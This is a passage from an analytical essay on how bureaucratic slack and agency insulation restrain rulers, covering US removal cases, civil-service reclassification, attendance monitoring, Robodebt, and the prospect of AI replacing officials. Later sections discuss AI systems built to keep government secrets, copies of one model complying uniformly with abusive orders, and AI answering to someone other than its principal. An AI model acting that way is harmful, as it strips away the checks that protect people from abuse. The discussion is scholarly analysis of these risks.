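The political scientist Terry Moe saw more conflict in agency design. A group that wins power can create whatever agency it likes, but, as he put it, "it does not own what it creates". Its opponents may control the agency after the next election. Moe argued in 1989 that the winners therefore protect the agency while they can, by writing detailed mandates, hiring professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. These measures also stop the winners from steering the agency themselves, and Moe thought the winners would never choose them on technical grounds alone.

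The losers influence the design too, because the winners usually need some of their votes. Opponents who cannot prevent an agency's creation can use that influence to make it work badly. One of Moe's cases is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. According to the notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, unions feared losing power, so they gave OSHA awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and business used the compromise to impose a fragmented structure.

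Moe's argument weakens the case for designed friction as a safeguard. The employers who helped shape OSHA benefited if it was slow at everything, so they had no reason to slow only its unfair inspections. Such general slowness is close to the uniform slack in the earlier arithmetic. A right to be heard before the agency acts is more selective, because the people an order harms are the most likely to use it, but it works best for those who can afford a lawyer.

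### When is protection worth its price?

Moe expected uncertainty about elections to make politicians insulate their agencies. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, found that this depends on how often a party expects to win and how much less effective insulation makes its programme. Suppose a programme gives a party's supporters benefits worth 10 a year while the party holds power, and nothing once its opponents take over and dismantle the programme. An insulated version works less well and gives them only 6 a year, but it survives every election. A party that holds power 20% of the time gets an average of 2 a year without insulation and 6 with it, so it insulates. A party that holds power 80% of the time gets an average of 8 without insulation, so it does not insulate.

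If the parties are evenly matched, each gets 5 without insulation, so both insulate if the protected version is worth 6 and neither does if it is worth 4. De Figueiredo's model also includes how the two programmes affect each other, but it gives the same pattern. He concludes that electorally weak groups are the most likely to insulate. Their programmes then perform worse than those of stronger groups, which may seem to confirm that weak groups govern badly.

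Parties can also protect each other's programmes without legal rules, by sparing them in the hope of the same treatment later. In de Figueiredo's model, a party that dismantles its rival's programme loses that cooperation for good. Suppose each party values what happens after the next election 90% as much as what happens now. If both have an even chance of winning, they can cooperate as long as having both programmes is worth at least 55% as much to each party as having only its own. If one party wins 80% of the time, it will cooperate only if having both is worth at least 82% as much, because it is seldom out of power and so has less need for its rival's restraint.

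De Figueiredo illustrates the model with early radio regulation and American tariffs, but two cases cannot test it. If he is right, mutual restraint fails where people need protection most, because a ruler who does not expect to leave office need not fear retaliation. A party of would-be autocrats that expects to lose an election also has a strong motive to insulate its own appointees before it leaves office.

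### How long insulated agencies last

Lewis followed 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59%) no longer existed in their original form. Many were merged or reorganised, and other agencies nearly always took over their work. Lewis counted these as terminations because he wanted to know whether the original design lasted.

Insulated agencies lasted longer. Lewis estimated that an agency exempt from the White House's normal budget review had nearly a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance, compared with 25% for those without fixed terms. Agencies whose boards had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely to survive as those without such a rule. The estimates account for differences in size, function and the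 politics of the time when Congress or the president created the agency.

These are projections from a statistical model, because few of the agencies had existed for fifty years. The evidence on fixed terms is also weak, since chance alone would produce a result at least as strong about one time in ten.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies survive partly because new laws are hard to pass and partly because Congress has less reason to abolish them, since they stay closer to what its middle members want than agencies under a president's control do. He assumes this second reason and does not demonstrate it, because nobody has a measure of policy that works for every agency. But it fits his finding that agencies were about 65% more likely to end in a given year when the president's party was different from the one that held the White House when they were created. The risk was also higher when one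 party controlled both Congress and the presidency. On this account, an insulated agency needs allies in at least one branch of government.

Politicians also change their minds about insulating agencies when they change jobs. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways and argued that transport should be "no political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and unresponsive, and came to support a single department that he could direct.

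However, an agency can survive without staying independent. It can keep its name, staff and budget while the president replaces its leaders, and it would still be counted as a success for insulation in Lewis's data.

### Slaughter and Cook

The best-known way to insulate an agency in the United States is to let the president dismiss its officials only for cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in this way. The Court reasoned that, unlike the postmaster in *Myers*, they did not exercise executive power.

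In his second term President Trump dismissed dozens of officials with such protection, including Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC's members issue binding rules, decide cases and sue on behalf of the United States, all of which the majority considered executive, so it concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The ruling covers only the FTC, but similar rules at dozens of other agencies have probably lost their force as well.

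Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the Constitutional Convention did not debate it, and that the ruling broke with practice going back to 1887. She also asked how the ruling would affect lower-ranking officers and civil servants who use some executive power, a question the majority left open.

Both the dissent and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested that Congress might not have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. In the earlier example, the House agreed to the law because it expected a policy near 45. If a court then strikes down the agency head's protection but leaves his powers in place, a president who wants a policy of 90 can get it. Congress can pass a law to take the powers back, but the president can veto it, so Congress may need two-thirds of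 both houses.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud before her appointment. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court left her in office and the Federal Reserve's protection in force. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses that the ruling was narrow. The justices refused, by 5 to 4, to lift a lower court's order that kept Cook in her job during her lawsuit, because she had not had a chance to answer the allegation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the Court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove her for cause.

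Congress can still restrain agencies in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to make decisions. If a five-member commission with three members from the president's party needed four votes to act, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But the president may now be able to dismiss the other two members, so Congress would have to require four votes however many seats were filled. Such rules can block abusive orders, but also the enforcement of laws that protect people.

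### Schedule Policy/Career

Insulation also protects lower-ranking officials. Most career federal employees have a right to notice and reasons before dismissal and can appeal to an outside board. On 6 February 2026 the government published a rule that removes these rights from jobs it considers "policy-influencing" and places in a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Trump first tried this in October 2020 under the name Schedule F. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. In June, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reported that Trump had ordered about 8,000 employees into the category and given agencies a week to comply. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

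The government presents the change as a remedy for slack. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) argues that presidents must delegate hundreds of thousands of statutory duties to career staff and cannot easily check that all these staff follow the president's priorities. Supervisors report that it is very hard to dismiss people for poor work or misconduct. The new rule would let them quickly remove staff who perform badly, take bribes or intentionally subvert the president's directives. The jobs will remain career posts with nonpartisan hiring. The office also argues that strong job protection is fairly recent. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced hiring on merit but left most dismissals to the president's discretion, veterans gained a right of appeal only in 1944, and other employees did not get a full outside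 review until the 1970s.

In the small model of supervision, appeals can make a penalty too weak to enforce an order. Suppose an official puts the burden of obeying at 30, made up of 10 for effort and 20 for dislike of the order. If the penalty for disobeying is 50, he obeys when the risk of detection is at least 60%. If half of all dismissals fail on appeal, the expected penalty for being caught falls to 25, which is less than 30, so no amount of checking will make him obey. Abolishing appeals brings the threshold back to 60%. But appeals also correct mistaken dismissals, and staff have less reason to obey if supervisors may dismiss them even when they do.

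Critics object that the category is too broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the government's guidance extends to people who view or circulate proposed regulations, which could include staff with little say over policy. Employees in these posts also fall outside the statute that lets an independent office investigate retaliation against whistleblowers. The rule requires agencies to write their own protections instead, so an official who reports his superiors may have to rely on a policy those superiors wrote. Many commenters argued that the change violates civil service law, but the government denies this. Of the 40,500 comments the government received, 94% opposed the proposal, although commenters are not a representative sample of the public.

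The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump revived the category, and a federal court in Washington paused the case until the final rule appeared. In March 2026 the court agreed that the union could file a new complaint within 14 days of a presidential order placing jobs in the category, and the June order started that period. The group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four other unions have filed a separate suit in Maryland. One issue is whether Congress let the president exempt jobs only when "necessary", and whether judges may decide what is necessary.

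The government also designed the rule with lawsuits in mind. In *NTEU v. Horner*, a court had rejected moving jobs out of the ordinary civil service because the personnel office had not justified it. Under the new rule, the president places the jobs in the category himself. The statute that lets judges review agencies' reasons does not apply to the president, so the unions may find his order harder to challenge. *Slaughter* may also help the government, because the majority's view of presidential power could apply to some of these employees.

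### Does insulation depend on the president's restraint?

Insulation lasted as long as it did partly because presidents showed restraint. The protection in *Humphrey's Executor* survived for 91 years, and for most of that time presidents rarely tested it. When Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, much of it collapsed within eighteen months, although Congress had repealed none of it. The protection also depended on the Court, which had been narrowing the precedent since 2010. Without that change, Slaughter would probably have won. Presidents can influence such changes because they choose the justices, and Trump had appointed three of the six in the *Slaughter* majority.

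Cook's case shows that insulation can hold against an unrestrained president, as long as a court orders him to comply and he obeys. It also matters who holds the job during the lawsuit. Cook kept her seat and her vote throughout. A lower court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order, so she was out of office months before Trump won the case.

Insulation is therefore stronger than a president's voluntary restraint, but it needs someone outside his control who is willing to enforce it. A president who defied the courts could remove a protected official by cutting off her salary and locking her out of her office. She would then depend on colleagues refusing to carry out those instructions, which is the ordinary disobedience that insulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

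Insulation written into ordinary law also offers little protection against the danger that worried Tocqueville most, an oppressive majority. If the House, the Senate and the president all want 90, they can abolish the agency's protection and change the policy in a single law. Governments with a parliamentary majority can usually do this after any election. Lewis, citing work by Moe and Michael Caldwell, reports that parties in parliamentary systems protect their policies in other ways, such as paying benefits early and to many people so that repeal becomes unpopular. This can protect a pension, but it does little to protect a minority when the majority supports persecuting it.

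## What happens to slack when machines supervise or replace officials?

A ruler who wants less slack can use machines to watch his officials or to do their work. Watching raises the chance of catching officials who disobey, as in the small model of supervision, but it changes nothing unless someone then punishes them. Trials in India show how easily the punishment can fail to happen.

### Cameras and time clocks in India

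Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, ran village schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. In August 2003 teachers were absent 44% of the time. The next month the charity gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools and left 56 others as they were. A pupil took a time-stamped photograph of the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month if they came for fewer than ten days, and 50 more for each further day. Teachers at the other schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

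*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports that unannounced visits over 30 months found 21% of teachers absent in schools where a charity used cameras to tie pay to attendance, and 42% absent in the others. After a year, test scores in the camera schools were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 57th percentile. The paper's statistical model attributes the whole difference in attendance to the pay. The cameras mattered because they let the charity pay for attendance. Teachers in the other schools faced only a threat of dismissal, and the charity dismissed nobody during the trial.

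These teachers worked on yearly contracts rather than as civil servants, and many qualified people wanted their jobs. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluates a similar scheme that Seva Mandir later tried with government nurses in the same district. Nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked time-and-date machine. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and the government would suspend her if she did it again.

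At health posts with a single nurse, the charity monitored attendance on Mondays. From May to October 2006, nurses were present on 59% of monitored days, compared with 30% at comparison posts. From November 2006 to June 2007, attendance was 43% in both groups.

Some nurses broke their machines, a few apparently by throwing them at a wall, because a nurse without a working machine did not have to stamp. Their supervisors also accepted more and more "exempt days" for fieldwork that nobody could check. Banerjee and colleagues think the supervisors could not openly refuse a scheme that the district head wanted, but had to face the nurses' complaints themselves. Exempt days let the supervisors follow the rules on paper, so the district head had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

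The supervisors' behaviour fits the definition of sabotage, and the small model shows why it worked. If a machine records every absence but the supervisor excuses four out of five, the chance of a penalty is 20%. That is just enough to make an indifferent official work, but far too low to make one who dislikes the order by 20 do so. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes quickly fail from the inside if supervisors have any discretion over penalties.

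What patients lost is less clear. Even when the nurses attended, no more people came to see them. Many villagers distrusted the nurses and suspected that they only wanted to sterilise people, even without consent. If the villagers were right about some nurses, better attendance, which is all a time clock measures, would have brought more pressure to be sterilised as well as more malaria treatment.

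Patients gained when the state government of Karnataka installed thumbprint readers at about 140 of 322 health centres. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014) found that staff attendance rose by about 15% and the share of babies born weighing under 2,500 grams fell by 26%. Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians came to work more often, but the doctors in charge of the centres did not.

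The state had designed this scheme itself, yet did not use the data to deduct leave from absent staff. Officials feared that doctors, who could earn more in private practice, would quit. This fear had some basis, because monitored staff were less satisfied and monitored centres found it harder to recruit nurses. The government had in effect been offering its rural staff slack as part of their compensation. A ruler who tolerates slack to retain staff will not end it just because a machine can measure it.

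### Readings that officials could not edit

China had more success with its pollution figures. City officials used to supply the figures to the central government, which promoted officials who met its targets. From 2014 the government installed monitors that automatically published readings in real time. The programme covered 654 stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring*.

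Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the monitors arrived at each station. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become dirtier that same day, so the old figures had probably left out about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

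The Rajasthan nurses' stamps went through supervisors who wanted to excuse the nurses, whereas the Chinese readings bypassed the officials who had a motive to change them. The Chinese readings were also public, unlike those from the private monitoring system discussed earlier. But a government could install the same sensors and keep the readings to itself.

All of these schemes monitored useful work, so their results cannot show how monitoring would affect abusive orders. In the small model, officials under moderate checking slack on only some orders, and under heavy checking they don't slack at all. So if officials dislike a ruler's abusive orders, the first monitors he adds may mostly improve useful work, while adding more would mostly enforce the abuses.

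### Reading the staff's messages

Software that reads officials' messages might show what they think of their orders, whereas a time clock records only attendance. Rozenshtein (2025) reports in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the US government began using AI on its employees' emails in 2025. In January, it sent federal workers an email headed "Fork in the Road" that offered deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to review and classify the replies. The government later emailed employees to ask what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was critical to their agency's mission.

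Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, gives this account second-hand. He infers that software able to judge whether work is critical could also assess loyalty or dissent. He points out that the government manages federal email centrally, that its employees have little legal privacy at work, and that Meta cannot stop anyone from using an openly available model for this purpose.

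The inference goes beyond what DOGE reportedly did. Sorting replies to a direct question is much easier than detecting sabotage, because a saboteur's emails can look obedient. But a poor detector can still frighten people into obeying. Suppose 100 of 10,000 officials are quietly resisting, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 resisters and 495 loyal officials, so 86% of those flagged are loyal. If the government punishes everyone flagged, a resister is still 75 percentage points more likely to be punished than a loyal official. In the small model, a gap of 60 points is enough for the official who dislikes an order by 20 to obey it.

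Software that reads officials' messages could also isolate them from one another. The Italians who stalled over the Jewish refugees had agreed among themselves to stall, and Brazilian officials were more willing to resist openly when their peers supported them. Officials who know that software reads their email can still talk in a corridor, but they will find it harder to learn what colleagues in another city think.

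### From the front desk to the design office

When software takes over officials' work, the choices they used to make move elsewhere. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, traces this shift in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials at first judged each case themselves, as in Lipsky's account of front-line work. Later they filled in forms on a screen that guided their decisions. Eventually the software processed most cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mainly answered questions, handled complaints and maintained the system.

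Somebody still has to decide what an unclear law means. A caseworker might decide whether one particular student who sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week lives at home. A software designer has to decide in advance for every applicant, perhaps by setting the limit at four nights. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved from front-line staff to the people who translate the law into software. Applicants no longer depend on one clerk's mood, but a mistake or an unfair choice in the design affects all of them.

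Automation leaves a ruler with far fewer people to control. A minister who could check 200 cases a year would see almost none of the work of 10,000 caseworkers, but he could closely follow the work of five people designing an automated system. If each of the five had a 99% chance of complying, all five would comply about 95% of the time. But a designer who did resist would have much more influence than a caseworker had.

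### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a bad rule. The welfare agency, Centrelink, based each fortnight's benefit on what the person had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what employers had paid the person over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015 the government used software to compare the two agencies' records. If they did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the software spread the total earnings evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

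Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. The software averages her 26,000 dollars over the whole year and treats her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. If that income would have cut her benefit by 400 dollars a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing.

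Centrelink staff had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they had generally looked for better evidence first, for example by asking employers. The new scheme removed most of this checking and left recipients to prove the debt wrong. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The method was also unlawful, because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, which an average does not show. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them.

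The government had received many warnings. Its own lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation, but the proposal to the cabinet left this out. Some compliance officers told their superiors that the debts were wrong. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish such decisions, few other recipients learned of them. The government conceded a test case only in November 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, condemned the scheme in 2023.

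The software used simple arithmetic, not AI, and it worked as its designers intended, so a more reliable machine would have sent the same letters. The scheme mainly removed the staff time that each case had required. An officer who has to telephone employers can process only a limited number of people, and she may discover that the debt is false. Some officials had averaged incomes themselves, so not all of them would have refused out of conscience. After automation, staff who objected could complain, but withholding their work no longer stopped the letters.

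This protection was accidental, and the same shortage of time would also have kept officers from finding people who really had been overpaid. But a slower administration would have been much better for the people who received false debts.

### A leader's preferences in every decision

Robodebt applied one rule in one agency, but Rozenshtein argues that AI could spread a leader's general preferences through the whole executive branch. A president has time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 important issues and leaves the rest to officials. Aides could train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts and use it to check every memo. The model could produce a presidential "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labels, even if he had never thought about either. His staff would keep the model accurate by asking him about a small sample of its answers.

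Rozenshtein asks whether bureaucratic slack, professional independence and expert dissent are "what stands between us and tyranny". He thinks technology that exists now, or will within a few years, could remove much of this obstacle. The legal scholar Michael Livermore reaches a similar conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. He rejects the usual assumption of principal-agent theory that an agent should faithfully carry out the principal's wishes. He argues that even elected leaders in a liberal democracy should meet resistance from officials who object or demand reasons. He thinks keeping people in the process is not enough if they sit in separate cubicles and click "approve", because they need to be able to argue with one another and push back.

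*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes how abuses might follow when AI replaces officials. Human subordinates have their own moral and political commitments, and a later government may prosecute them. An AI system has no such incentives by default. Nobody can threaten software with prison, so the restraint in Dragu and Polborn's model would not apply to it. The people who give it instructions can still fear prison, but there may be very few of them.

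AI systems would also be less likely than human officials to expose an abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues note that insiders revealed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the torture at Abu Ghraib. They expect governments to build AI systems that keep secrets, and therefore to give them the most controversial work. A police force made up of such systems would not have given the warnings that some officers gave before the July 1942 roundup in Paris.

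Automation could also outpace the courts, which can stop an unlawful policy only if they have time to act. An AI system could freeze a million bank accounts before a judge had read the first complaint. The victims would then have to seek compensation, which is harder to get from the federal government. They might not be able to prove who was responsible, since an AI system acting online does not have to reveal that it works for the government. Speed mattered even with Robodebt's ordinary software. Nearly three years passed between Carney's first ruling and the government's concession, and the letters continued for most of that time.

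Laws also become harsher when officials enforce them without exception, because legislators often set strict rules and severe penalties assuming that officials will overlook minor cases. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, whom police rarely punish for it.

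### What would still need people

The prediction that AI will give a leader control depends on several further assumptions. A model's estimate of what the president would want is not an order from him, and he can check only a few of these estimates. The people who train the model decide which of his contradictory remarks count most. Schneier and Sanders add in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) that the companies behind the most widely used models can change them in ways outsiders cannot see. A president could pressure these companies but would also depend on them.

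DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects AI to centralise power more by sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office than by sending the president's preferences down to every clerk. The model would draw on separate streams of classified and unclassified data and advise the president directly. This could reduce the hidden information that gives officials much of their freedom. But officials would still supply some of the data, and they could enter excuses in a database as easily as General Roatta's staff put them in a letter.

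Many abuses also require physical force. Rozenshtein imagines software that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends orders to immigration officers, who follow them blindly. But officers still have to knock on doors, and some may arrive late or warn a neighbour. Automation would most easily remove the kind of slack that Heldring found in western Germany's less bureaucratic towns, where officials kept poorer records. It would have less effect on a policeman like Théophile Larue, unless software also planned the arrests too late for him to warn anyone.

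Some abuses need no physical force. A government can stop a pension, cancel a licence, open a tax audit or block a payment entirely by computer. Nixon's aides needed the tax commissioner's cooperation to start their audits. If software had selected the cases, they might have needed only someone who could change its instructions.

### Seventy copies of one model

Replacing many officials with one model also makes the decisions less independent. Suppose an abusive order needs the cooperation of 70 independent officials, the same number as the agreements in Oakland, and each official has a 99% chance of complying. Now suppose 70 copies of one AI model replace them, and the model also has a 99% chance of complying. If the copies always agree, either all comply or none does.

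| | Seventy independent officials | Seventy copies that always agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number who refuse | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that all comply | 49% | 99% |
| Chance that all refuse | almost zero | 1% |

The copies are no more obedient on average than the officials, but they are much worse at stopping an order that one refusal would block. If each refusal protects only some of the victims, the same number escape on average with officials as with copies. For example, if each official or copy has to arrest 100 of 7,000 people, an average of 70 escape in both cases. With independent officials, at least 100 people escape about half the time. With copies, everyone is usually caught, but all 7,000 escape one time in a hundred.

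Copies of a model also repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose a caseworker wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, and a colleague who reviews the rejections independently overlooks 10% of these errors, leaving about 100 people wrongly rejected. If a model makes the same errors and a copy of it reviews the rejections, the copy may overlook all 1,000.

Real copies of a model would not always act alike, because they would receive different files and instructions. If each copy refused an abusive order 1% of the time, and they all decided alike in half of cases and independently in the other half, all 70 would comply about 74% of the time. The actual refusal rate could be far higher or lower. A government could also use several different models, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

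Replacing officials with copies of one system also makes it easier to change a policy. Schneier and Sanders warn that one new instruction could redirect an automated welfare programme to favour one group over another. A president who wants human caseworkers to do the same has to persuade, threaten or replace thousands of them.

### What citizens could gain

The same speed would help a government that voters had chosen for good reasons. Officials could no longer hold back a programme they disliked, so each party's voters would get what they had voted for. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could let new leaders act quickly on their voters' wishes. Rozenshtein favours using AI in government because he expects faster service, better compliance and less bias.

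Delay can harm people in ordinary administration. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* cites a figure of 30,000 Americans who die each year while waiting for disability benefit decisions, and suggests that AI could shorten the wait by reviewing documents. Not all of them would have qualified, and faster decisions would not have saved their lives, but many lost money they were entitled to because of slack that protected nobody.

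Software could also treat people more equally. A program that applies one rule to everyone would end the kind of favouritism Tocqueville found in France, provided the rule is fair. Livermore acknowledges this benefit in criminal sentencing, where the choice of judge can decide whether someone goes to prison. But he worries that prosecutors and defence lawyers would have less room to respond to circumstances that no rule anticipated.

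A machine that faithfully followed its instructions would not exceed them to win promotion. Provincial leaders in China had careers to advance when they took extra grain from the villages, while a program told to collect the quota would have stopped at the quota. This advantage depends on the instructions, because a program told to collect as much grain as possible would be as dangerous as the most ambitious provincial leader.

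The main argument for automation in Albania is that it could reduce corruption. The government announced that an AI avatar would select the winners of all public supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, according to The Regulatory Review. Livermore thinks this may be a defensible use, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognised problem and comparing bids looks like a technical task. But he adds that officials sometimes use contracts to bring new communities into politics, and that a system designed by the governing coalition could block this source of rival power. Although the software cannot take bribes, a bidder could still bribe someone who sets its criteria. The announcement is not evidence that the system chooses contractors well or without human help.

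### How much have governments automated?

The US government has many AI projects but has given them few difficult decisions. In 2023 it began an inventory that eventually listed more than 1,000 uses in over 38 departments and agencies, according to Bullock and colleagues. Most of these produced or simplified data, made predictions or supported officials' decisions. There were still no AI agents that could complete varied and complex tasks by themselves. The Biden administration later disclosed more than 2,000 applications in development, including tools to assess disaster damage and find fraudulent medical bills.

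The number of projects measures lost slack poorly, because a translation tool and a system that stops benefits each count as one. The Trump administration has pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. DOGE introduced a tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, but in September 2025 Schneier on Security reported few successful examples of automation. In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues still judged that the most advanced AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

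Older habits also persist alongside the new systems. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on this slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

Slack can also weaken the protections around an AI system. An official who approves every name on a computer's list without reading it is shirking, but in a way that helps the ruler. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that human oversight could become meaningless when users did not follow oversight procedures properly. They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems can enable abuse, the latter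 because no single body is clearly responsible. The six cases cannot show how common these problems are, since the researchers chose systems with enough public documentation to study.

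## Would AI administrators carry out orders faithfully?

Predictions that AI will end slack depend on AI doing as it is told. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would soon say "jump" and millions of software agents would ask "how high?" Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who quote him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, tentatively bet that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than either its critics or its enthusiasts expect.

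Faithful execution means carrying out what the principal ordered and meant, no more and no less. To do this, an AI system has to meet five requirements:

1. It understands the order.
2. It has true information.
3. It tries to do what the principal meant.
4. It stays within its authority.
5. It answers to nobody else.

If a system met each requirement 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would carry out about 77% of its orders faithfully. Its failures on the other 23% would not necessarily protect anyone. A system that misreads an arrest order may arrest the wrong person, and one that also takes orders from someone else may be obeying someone worse.

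### Understanding the order

Language models are good at applying a general policy to a particular case. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy. A model could explain in detail what the strategy means for makers of ball bearings, even if no senior official had written guidance for them. But it might give two officials different answers if they worded the question differently. An official with his own agenda could keep rewording his question until he got the answer he wanted, and then cite it as policy.

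Orders can also be unclear because the ruler has not decided what he wants. Farrell and Shalizi recall that the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Suppose a minister tells a welfare system to reduce both fraud and waiting times. More checks will catch more fraud but make honest applicants wait longer. The system will settle on some balance, but nobody can tell whether it matches the minister's intention, because he never chose a balance himself. More computing power does not solve this problem, though a clearer order might.

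Statistical models also do worse in unusual cases, and may give no sign of it, because developers train them to perform well on average. A clerk can use a strange case to improve her understanding of the policy, whereas software applies what it has already learned. Most of these mistakes will therefore fall on people whose lives do not fit the usual pattern, whatever the purpose of the order.

### Repeating a ruler's errors back to him

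An AI system that interprets its orders perfectly can still act on false records. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, so officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders used a language model to assess these officials instead, the officials could have their staff write documents that the model would rate highly. Farrell and Shalizi expect the contest between leaders and officials to continue in this form, and they do not claim to know who would win.

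The ruler's own beliefs can distort the records too. Farrell argued earlier, with the political scientists Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, that AI can repeat an autocrat's errors back to him and that he will take them for independent evidence. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 100 oppose the government. The ruler distrusts the north, so his police investigate 80% of the people there and only 20% in the south. They find 80 opponents in the north and 20 in the south. A system trained on these records will rate northerners as four times as dangerous as southerners. If the ruler then moves more police to the north, the next records will seem to confirm his suspicion even more strongly.

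A newspaper or a frank governor could tell the ruler that the south is just as discontented, but he may have censored the newspaper and frightened the governor. According to research cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, authoritarian states also suppress the open dissent that would give an AI system data for predicting unrest. They may also build in blind spots deliberately. Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. An official who relies on such a model for advice may not learn about problems that embarrass the party.

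These errors weaken the ruler, but they do not reliably protect his subjects. In the example, opponents in the south are safer, but everyone in the north is in more danger. During the Great Leap Forward, provinces exaggerated their harvests and the central government took grain based on those figures. Software given the same figures would have calculated the same levies. Governments can sometimes get around false reports, as China did when automatic pollution monitors bypassed officials who had been falsifying readings, though loyalty is much harder to measure with a sensor than smoke is.

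### Instructions to cheat

The most direct comparison of human and machine willingness to carry out orders comes from experiments with small frauds. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people watch a die roll ten times and report the results. For each roll, they earn the number they report in cents, so someone who reports ten sixes earns 60 cents whatever the die showed.

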